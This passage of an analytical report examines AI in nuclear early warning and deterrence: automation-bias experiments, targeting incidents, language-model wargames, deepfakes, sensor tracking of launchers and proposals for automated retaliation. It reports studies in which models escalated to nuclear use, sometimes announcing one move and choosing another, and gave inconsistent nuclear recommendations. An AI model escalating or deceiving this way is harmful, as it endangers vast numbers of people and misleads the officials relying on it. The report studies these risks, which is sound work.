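*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

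Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. After adjusting for other factors, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that, with AI advice, people with the least background in AI would switch 20% of the time, people in the middle 25%, and people with the most 16%. A little knowledge of AI seems to produce more reliance on it than none or a lot. The differences are modest, though, and few participants were experts, since only 25 of 9,016 answered both test questions about AI correctly. The switching rate also includes people who followed correct advice, so it doesn't measure bias alone.

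In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by eye. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%.

Those percentages understate the problem because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. A separate analysis covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for skill, knowledge of AI and other differences. In those rounds, the cadets followed the advice about 8% of the time and the civilians 18%.

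Military training may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the groups differed in other ways. The civilians lived in nine countries and took the test three years earlier. They also scored only 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, while the cadets scored 77%, so the civilians had more reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust of AI far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis apparently includes rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The study had 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of nine conditions, which should give about 524 rounds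 with AI advice in total, and the analysis has 516.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. This is sensible, but it means an overstated test result could mislead well-trained staff. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Staff may therefore be most likely to accept a false alarm from a classifier that has been right for years. Petrov, by contrast, was using a new system that he already distrusted.

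The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no alert. In early warning, such an error would mean missing an attack. Judging a picture in seven seconds is also very different from joining a conference call with twenty people, some of whom may object.

Neither experiment used a language model. The adviser was only a description and a short recommendation, whereas a language model can give reasons at length. Those reasons might help a user spot a mistake or make a wrong answer more persuasive. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that software reduces automation bias when it prompts users to check its output independently, and that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on nuclear policy but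 leaves their effect on human decisions to future research. The size of automation bias among people advised by a language model in a nuclear crisis is therefore unknown.

### Patriot missiles and a school in Minab

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified both aircraft as incoming missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice of relying on the automated settings by default made matters worse.

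Patriot's software followed hand-written rules, so these accidents are evidence about automation in general and not about machine learning. But the operators were in a similar position to a nuclear warning team. They expected missiles, had very little time, and risked being hit if they waited and the machine was right.

People have also made the opposite mistake of distrusting a computer that was right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A rule to always distrust the computer would not have prevented the shootdown.

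The evidence is much less complete for the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). More than 120 of the dead were reportedly children. Commentators soon linked the strike to AI. By 24 March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) had quoted a Ukrainian drone developer who thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

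Most public information about AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. EconoTimes relays Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The fullest summary is in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). It lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes, although its headline names only AI.

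The Pentagon opened an inquiry into the matter in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a related intelligence review had been delayed. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, when David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision.

There is good evidence that American forces used Maven heavily in the war, and second-hand evidence that it recommended this site. There is no public evidence of which data it used or whether anyone checked them. Analysts working by hand from the same old images might have chosen the same target. If so, the main failure was in the data, although faster targeting may have left less opportunity to notice the problem.

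US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI verification could help if the checking software receives newer images than the software it checks. If both use the same outdated files, the check will probably confirm the wrong target.

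### Language models in simulated crises

A language model could also advise leaders on how to respond to a warning. Even a government that has pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons could let a model draft the options. Most evidence on how models would advise leaders comes from simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. In each run, a single model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. A second model then described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 runs.

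All five models escalated at first, sometimes abruptly. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1% to 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Because a run contained hundreds of actions, GPT-3.5 still averaged about one attack per run. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, chose nuclear attack for about 7% of its actions.

Those models are now obsolete, and the results depended on how the researchers set them up. Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with limited safety training. When they told it to write down de-escalation strategies before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and its nuclear attacks, already rare, stopped. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

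The evidence is thin, since the study used one model and ten runs per setting. It also measured only how far the model escalated, not whether it protected the country it was playing. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model this much more cautious, a careless or hostile instruction might make it more aggressive just as easily.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a game closer to a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one and notified only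 the side that had made the move.

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table gives the share of those sides that reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

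Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but his method may overstate this. He counted every move at or above the rung for a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher rungs are only threats. A side that threatened the enemy's cities without firing a nuclear weapon would count as having used one. The overcount may be small, since Payne seems to mention only three cases of such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. All-out war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule turned two lesser moves by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

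The game's rules and instructions encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a threat against cities had its full effect only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not have the numerical scores, but they could track the territorial balance from turn to turn. The instructions for one scenario stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A human player might well have struck first under those instructions too.

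The effect of deadlines is more worrying for early warning. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from deploying tactical weapons to the verge of strategic attack. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. Still, a missile warning leaves only minutes to decide, and a model that appeared cautious in tests without a deadline might behave differently under one.

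Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing AI as an adviser. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Recommendations to threaten or use them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

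GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's, with very different results. Part of the difference is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in 28% of such games (1 − 0.98^16). The rest probably comes from the incentives, the opponents and the build-up of events in a long game. A model's rate of nuclear use therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model.

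The models' answers were also inconsistent. When a crisis question was repeated five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some repetitions and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore get conflicting advice. Less random settings would make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

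The recommendations also varied by country. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea but only 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But an American officer who used a model to predict what North Korea would do could mistake a stereotype in the training data for intelligence about North Korea's intentions.

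These studies are a poor guide to how a model would help with a warning. None asked a model to decide whether an alarm was real. In Payne's first-strike scenario, the players were told that the enemy was preparing to attack, but they had no sensor data to check. Rivera and Payne also let models act without a human, whereas the influence of a model that only advises depends on who reads its advice and how critically. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Payne cites a 2024 study in which models behaved more aggressively than national security experts in a US–China crisis, but that study also used old models.

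The studies also don't cover the strongest public models of December 2026, which include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Newer models may reason better about a crisis, but that would not necessarily make them more restrained. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that a government would need to test the exact version of any model many times, with and without a deadline, before using it as an adviser.

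### Finding paths to war that people miss

The case for using language models is stronger outside a crisis. Elbaum and Panter note that planners can run far more simulations with models than with human players. Payne argues that thousands of such games could test alliances and deterrence in ways that would be too expensive with people.

Running many games matters because dangerous sequences may be rare. If a path to nuclear use appears in 1% of games, a set of 21 games has a 19% chance of including it, while a set of 300 has a 95% chance. Planners could collect the games that end in nuclear use, look for early moves they have in common, and ask human experts whether those moves are plausible.

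Payne's games include sequences that a planner could test in a human exercise to find out whether people make the same mistakes. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint until near the deadline, and Gemini came to predict restraint. GPT-5.2 then launched a large nuclear campaign just after Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. In another, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rated each other's threats as highly credible, which many theorists would expect to deter both sides, but the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Each sequence comes from a single game, which proves little on its own.

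Running more simulations can't reveal a path that the models never take. In roughly 650 choices, no model in Payne's games picked any of the eight options for making a concession. The Cuban missile crisis ended with concessions: the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and the United States secretly promised to remove its own from Turkey. A map drawn only from these games would show many ways into a nuclear war but omit the way the most dangerous real crisis ended. How often a path occurs in the games also doesn't measure its probability in the real world. Payne says such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human behaviour.

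### False reports and deepfakes

Even a sound adviser can go wrong if someone feeds it, or the leader, a convincing lie. The lie can be as simple as text on a website. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a fabricated online news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.

AI makes it easier to impersonate a specific person. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's recently departed foreign minister. Cardin ended the call when the caller began asking suspicious questions, including one about firing long-range missiles into Russia. In July 2025 the State Department warned that an impostor had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three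 foreign ministers and other officials.

None of these fakes reached a missile-warning system, and a future one could probably do harm without reaching one. Warning data travel over dedicated links, and officers authenticate launch orders with codes. But a leader's view of the political situation comes from many less protected sources, including television, allies and a mobile phone, and that view affects how believable an alarm seems. In the earlier example of a single warning channel, a crisis raised the chance that an alarm was real from 0.1% to 50%. A fake that wrongly persuaded a leader that such a crisis had begun could make a routine false alarm seem 50% likely to be real, without altering any sensor data.

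Software that looks for signs of fakery can help, but it faces the same problem with rare events as missile warning. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine messages. If one message in 1,000 is fake, only about one in 22 flagged messages is fake. If an enemy is running a campaign and one message in ten is fake, about 84% of flagged messages are fake. Forgers can also test their work against any detector they can obtain. Wrongly flagging a genuine message can also be dangerous, for example if it is a rival's offer to stand down.

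Checking where a message came from is often safer than judging it by how it looks, and it can be done without AI. An official who doubts a call can ring back on a known line, and a government can attach a digital signature to its messages that a forger can't copy.

AI could be more useful for checking a report against other evidence. A claim that a nuclear weapon has exploded should match data from satellites and seismic stations, and software could search those records in seconds. But there may be no physical evidence to check a recording of a rival leader ordering an attack. Officials would have to find out where the recording came from, which could take much longer than the few minutes a missile warning allows.

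## How do rival states react when one side can detect more?

Nuclear weapons can survive a first strike because they are hard to destroy or hard to find. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the examples of silos under concrete and steel, submarines in the deep ocean, and missile launchers on lorries scattered through forests and mountains. Better sensors threaten the weapons that depend on hiding. A country that improves its sensors only to get earlier warning may therefore make a rival fear for its own second-strike capability.

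The threat to the rival depends on the sensor. An infrared warning satellite does little to help find a parked launcher or a submerged submarine, though it can help guide interceptors towards missiles fired in retaliation. Radar satellites, cameras and fusion software are more worrying because a program that can recognise a launcher preparing to fire can probably also recognise one that is hiding.

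Critics of better detection argue that when one country gets better at tracking another's weapons, the other starts to fear a disarming strike, a first strike that would leave it unable to retaliate. They say it then builds more warheads, spreads them out, prepares to launch on warning, or lets officers launch without an order from the leader. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that a combination of new technologies could allow continuous tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, weakening deterrence and setting off an arms race.

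### How many launchers have to survive

Suppose a country wants to be 95% sure that at least five of its warheads would land on an enemy that had struck first. Each launcher carries one missile with one warhead, and each missile has an 80% chance of working. Nine launchers would have to survive the first strike. If the enemy had a missile defence that stopped half the warheads, 21 would have to survive.

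Now suppose the enemy destroys 90% of the launchers it locates. For enough to survive on average, the country needs this many at the start:

launchers needed = survivors needed / (1 − 0.9 × share located)

| Share of launchers the enemy locates | Launchers needed, no missile defence | Launchers needed, defence stops half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 39 |
| 90% | 48 | 111 |
| 99% | 83 | 193 |

If an enemy learns to locate 90% of a country's launchers instead of half, the country needs nearly three times as many. A large nuclear power already has enough, but a small one may not. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), SIPRI researchers Chernavskikh and Palayer similarly expect large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

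The same arithmetic shows why launch on warning is appealing. A country that fires before the attack lands needs only nine launchers, or 21 against the missile defence, no matter how well the enemy can track them.

The formula gives averages, but the real outcome could be far from average, because a single tracking method may find nearly every launcher if it works and almost none if it fails. *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (Sethi, 2026) argues that this uncertainty keeps the foundation of deterrence intact, because nobody can be sure that a first strike would disarm the other side. But the side being tracked still has to worry that the method will work, and that fear can lead it to keep its missiles ready to fire.

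### Finding launchers on land

Information about a moving launcher goes out of date quickly. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres. If the attacker's image is 30 minutes old and its missiles take another 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 60 kilometres. Covering that circle would take roughly 144 warheads, or (60 / 5)². With a live image and a missile that arrives in ten minutes, the radius is 10 kilometres, and the same calculation gives four warheads. Roads and terrain would reduce both numbers.

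More satellites can provide more frequent images, and AI can search them faster. AI can also combine radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud, with ordinary photographs, which show details that radar misses. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* argues that a launcher crew would have to defeat both kinds of sensor at once, which is much harder than hiding from one. The article also notes that the combined system depends on data networks and satellite links, which an enemy could attack.

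In 2018 the American military was already increasing its spending on secret research into using AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere, according to DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*. By 2020 the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, according to FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020).

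Public results are much less impressive than the investment. Saalman lists a Chinese satellite, Jilin-1, whose AI reportedly identified small objects with 95% precision in 2022. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are correct, so the figure doesn't show how many the program missed. Another Chinese satellite tracked an American aircraft carrier that year, but a carrier is far larger than a mobile missile launcher and can't hide in a tunnel. No government appears to have published how often it finds a rival's mobile missiles.

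### Finding submarines

Light and radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so people searching for submarines rely mainly on sound. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that the only combination that really improves detection is AI with passive sonar, which listens for a submarine without sending out a pulse. He calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

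A good improvement in detection may still be too small. Suppose a passive sonar can detect a submarine 10 kilometres away, and better software doubles that range. Each sensor then covers four times the area, so covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 8,000 sensors instead of 32,000. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, a submarine could cancel the gain by emitting a quarter as much noise.

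Stefanick (2025) is also optimistic about submarines. He expects measures that protect them to improve faster than threats to them, partly because navies can use much of the same technology to protect their own fleets. He considers submarines reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

By contrast, an article from City St George's, University of London, predicts that AI and new sensors will leave submarines unable to move undetected. DW, the German broadcaster, reports a Chinese study in which an AI system found the submarine in about 95% of computer simulations. That result depends on how noisy the programmers made the submarine and how large an area the system searched. Sanchez's and Stefanick's assessments are more convincing than a simulation, though neither can rule out a surprise.

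Navies have to plan for that possibility because submarines stay in service for decades. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. Twenty years of safety from detection would cover only the early part of that service. If AI sped up research on detection, engineers might not be able to redesign the fleet in time.

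### Better sensors or better hiding?

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, makes the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to find. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Lieber and Press argued that accurate missiles had made silos more vulnerable, and that better sensors and faster data processing were doing the same to mobile forces. The Cold War offers some support for this, since the US Navy often tracked Soviet missile submarines at sea.

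RAND researcher Edward Geist reached a very different conclusion in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He expects deception to outpace detection because the side that hides can also use AI, for instance to design decoys and false signals that exploit weaknesses in the searcher's software.

Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 similar lorries. A program that recognises 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lorries produces 99 real targets and 100 false ones. If the country adds 400 decoys good enough to fool the program, an attacker would have 599 targets to hit. A decoy may cost far less than the warhead needed to destroy it.

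The 1991 Gulf War supports Geist. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks while Iraq used decoys, and a later official survey found no firm proof that the aircraft had destroyed even one launcher. But sensors have improved a great deal since then, and a modern decoy would have to look like a real launcher to cameras, radar and infrared sensors, and move like one too. An attacker that learned to recognise one decoy might be able to recognise them all.

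Some analysts in countries that would have to hide their forces share Geist's view of the options. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing that suggested using strategic deception, attacks on the enemy's sensors and adversarial AI to protect retaliatory forces. But the report also predicted that these measures would make misjudgements more likely.

Geist probably has the better case at present for submarines and for large countries with room to hide launchers. Lieber and Press's argument is stronger for a small country with few launchers and few roads. Even where Geist is right, deception may not reassure the country that uses it, because it can't find out whether its decoys have fooled the enemy. Geist and his colleague Andrew Lohn warned in 2018, in a passage that Sethi quotes, that AI might be destabilising because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty".

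### From fear to new weapons

Leaders can fear a disarming strike that their rival could not carry out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that deterrence might be undermined by the mere impression that an adversary can locate nuclear forces. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that Soviet officials gave the program selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions. Its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

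Chinese specialists have expressed a similar fear about tracking. The Tsinghua report said that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased concern in both China and Russia. It argued that AI could cause instability by making a country's threat to retaliate less credible, even if the country could still retaliate.

China is also building more warheads, and is on course to go from roughly 600 to around 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. FPRI argued in general terms that countries build more weapons to offset better tracking, and SIPRI's researchers think concern about advanced American conventional forces is probably one cause of China's build-up. China may also want greater status or a stronger position in a war over Taiwan, and nobody has measured how much of the growth is due to AI.

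Saalman describes an American example of interest in dispersal. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that AI and advanced sensors could threaten missile submarines and suggested exploring road-mobile intercontinental missiles as a supplement. On the evidence above, though, road-mobile missiles are easier to find than submarines. The United States has not adopted the idea, but the report shows that the country with some of the best sensors also worries about its own forces.

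For several years the Pentagon's annual reports on China have described a move towards launch on warning, supported by new silos, radars and satellites. This would be a major change for a country that, according to SIPRI's researchers, typically stores its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime. China's policy paper of November 2025 lists strategic early warning and rapid response among its aims, while repeating its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Better American tracking is only one plausible reason for a move towards launch on warning.

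No country is publicly known to have delegated launch authority because of AI. But leaders have delegated it for a related reason, the fear that an attack would kill them or cut them off. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances.

The country that can detect more may also become bolder. The closest experimental evidence comes from war games by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, in which some teams could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack, according to Schwartz and Horowitz's summary. The games tested hacking rather than the ability to find launchers, but either could make a first strike look more likely to succeed.

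These reactions matter even to a country that cares only about its own safety. Suppose two rivals each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of launching on a false alarm. One halves its risk with better software. The other feels threatened by the same upgrade and adopts launch on warning, which triples its risk. The combined risk rises from 2 to 3.5 in 10,000, and the country that improved its warning is now more likely to be attacked by mistake.

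### Golden Dome

A missile defence can add to the fear of a disarming strike. Pimpale explains in the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an attacker who can stop the surviving missiles doesn't need a perfect first strike.

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, each with one missile that has an 80% chance of working, and its rival's defence can stop at most 20 warheads. If the country fires first, about 80 missiles work and 60 warheads land. If the rival first destroys 81 of the launchers, only about 15 of the remaining missiles work, and the defence might stop them all. A defence could therefore look like preparation for a surprise attack even if it is too weak to protect its owner from one.

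President Donald Trump ordered the project now called Golden Dome in January 2025. The United States had previously designed its national missile defence mainly for small attacks by countries such as North Korea, but this order also covered attacks by major powers. The system does not yet exist, but in May 2025 China and Russia issued a joint statement calling the plan deeply destabilising and objecting to interceptors in orbit.

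Rival states are also developing ways to get past missile defences. Schwartz and Horowitz list Russian weapons designed for this, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, underwater drones and hypersonic gliders. Saalman notes that in August 2021 China tested a glider that travelled through low orbit before heading for its target. China's 2025 policy paper names missile penetration as another aim of its nuclear forces.

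The Russian and Chinese programmes are better evidence of a long-running response to American missile defence in general than of a reaction to Golden Dome, because they began before it. Russia announced most of its new weapons in 2018, and the Chinese test came more than three years before Trump's order. Golden Dome does give both countries a reason to continue, especially now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired.

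Missile defence could arguably also reduce the danger. If a warning system reported two or three missiles, a president who trusted the interceptors could fire them and wait instead of retaliating at once. It could also stop a missile launched by accident. These benefits require only a small system. China and Russia worry most about a large one, but they can't be sure that a small system would stay small.

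### What rivals know about each other's AI

The United States publishes the most about AI in its nuclear forces, according to Saalman's survey. Its nuclear laboratories use AI to model weapons, improve designs and monitor the stockpile. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models for general research and for work on nuclear security. The air force has used drones to inspect B-52 bombers, and in 2023 it planned to fit B-52s with pods whose sensors use AI. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI being used in the submarine-launched Trident II missile.

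Most information about China comes from technical journals, contracts and press reports. A state aerospace company started working in 2015 on machine learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars. Researchers at an air force early-warning academy have reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic gliders. Military units have also ordered image-analysis software for satellites, and underwater drones that might help find submarines.

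Indian documents rarely connect AI with nuclear weapons. A 2022 defence ministry report on military uses of AI does not contain the word "nuclear". But in 2025 the director of a government missile laboratory said the laboratory used AI to streamline production, including production of the Agni missiles that can carry nuclear warheads.

There is even less evidence of how Russia reacts. SIPRI's researchers cite Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. They also describe Russia's fear of other countries' drones. Ukraine has used drones with AI against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons.

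These examples show where AI may be present, but rarely what it does. Saalman often has to infer a use from the type of system, and many of the aircraft, satellites and drones she lists also serve conventional forces. She also found that China's official statements had changed. In November 2024 China joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a year later the Chinese policy paper referred only to human control of "relevant weapon systems". The change could be just a drafting choice, but a suspicious American planner would have to consider that it could be a retreat.

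Secrecy about sensors is hard to avoid. A country that can find its rival's submarines has good reason to hide this, since the rival would otherwise change its tactics, and a country that can't find them has no reason to admit it. The rival therefore learns very little from silence, and its planners may prepare as if its submarines can be found.

Preparing for the worst case can require many more launchers. Suppose planners think an enemy can probably locate 30% of their launchers but might be able to locate 95%. By the formula above, they need 13 launchers if the figure is 30% and 63 if it is 95%. If they build 63 and the enemy can locate only 30%, the enemy will see a force almost five times as large as the country needs and may conclude that the country is preparing to attack.

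### Retaliation by machine

A country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike could let a machine take over part of the decision to retaliate. The Soviet Union built such a system during the Cold War, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once officers had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

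Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic, and because it responded to explosions rather than warnings, a false missile track alone could not have triggered it. It may have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders who expected retaliation to follow their deaths had less reason to hurry. Its weakness was that a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accidental launch for example, might have met both conditions by setting off the sensors and cutting the link.

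In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, proposed that the United States might need its own version. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones were leaving too little time to respond before an attack crippled American command systems. They suggested that an AI-based system could carry out a response the president had chosen in advance.

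Their proposal addresses a real problem, but it would be more dangerous than Perimeter if the AI acted on warning data, because any false alarm that reached it could trigger a launch. If the AI acted only after explosions, it would do little for missiles in silos, which might already have been destroyed. American submarines can survive a first strike, so more reliable ways of sending them orders would solve much of the problem without letting a machine decide whether to launch.

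A government could also automate retaliation to make its threats more believable. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Automation removes the human reluctance to follow through. In three survey experiments in Britain, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes such threats more effective.

Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the other two, he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon, launched either on his own decision or automatically by an AI system. Members of the public read one of the two nuclear versions, and members of Parliament read both in random order. The table compares the automated threat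 with the one under Putin's control.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference (0.6 points higher) | Support for defying it about 9 points lower |

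The first experiment used stronger wording, including a statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement from the two later experiments, which may explain their weaker results. In the first experiment, people thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely with the automated system, but members of Parliament saw no clear difference.

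Oddly, automation made politicians more cautious without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when dealing with a machine, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The effect was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, so it is a limited reason to build such a system.

Real threats would also be harder to prove, because outsiders can't easily check whether software is active or whether someone can override it. In the experiments, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had switched the system on, but a real government might doubt that. The experiments show that automation might tempt a government seeking to intimidate its rivals, but they don't show that any government is planning it.

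### When better detection calms both sides

Better detection can also make leaders less likely to launch early. Suppose a leader thinks a mistaken launch would do 100 units of harm, and that waiting through a real attack would do 50 because so many missiles would be lost. Launching on warning then makes sense if the attack is more than 67% likely to be real (100 / 150). If most missiles would survive and waiting would do only 5 units of harm, the threshold rises to 95% (100 / 105). A leader who was 91% sure of an attack would launch in the first case and wait in the second.

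Information about a rival can also be reassuring. The Tsinghua report that raised concerns about launchers also argued that, where countries don't trust each other, better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information about the other side's intentions. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* similarly argues that satellites can ease fears of an impending attack, but warns that up-to-the-minute knowledge of where China keeps its mobile launchers could undermine its ability to retaliate.

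The most stabilising improvements show whether a rival's missiles are in flight without revealing where unlaunched missiles are hidden. A classifier that removes false tracks fits this description fairly well, unlike software that searches the countryside for parked launchers. Rivals may still doubt this distinction if both programs run on the same network.

A country can also benefit when its rival's warning improves. Postol estimates that Russian leaders get much less warning than American leaders. If better satellites gave Russia more time and fewer false alarms, Americans would be safer from a mistaken Russian launch.

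## Can AI help detect secret weapons work, nuclear tests and treaty violations?

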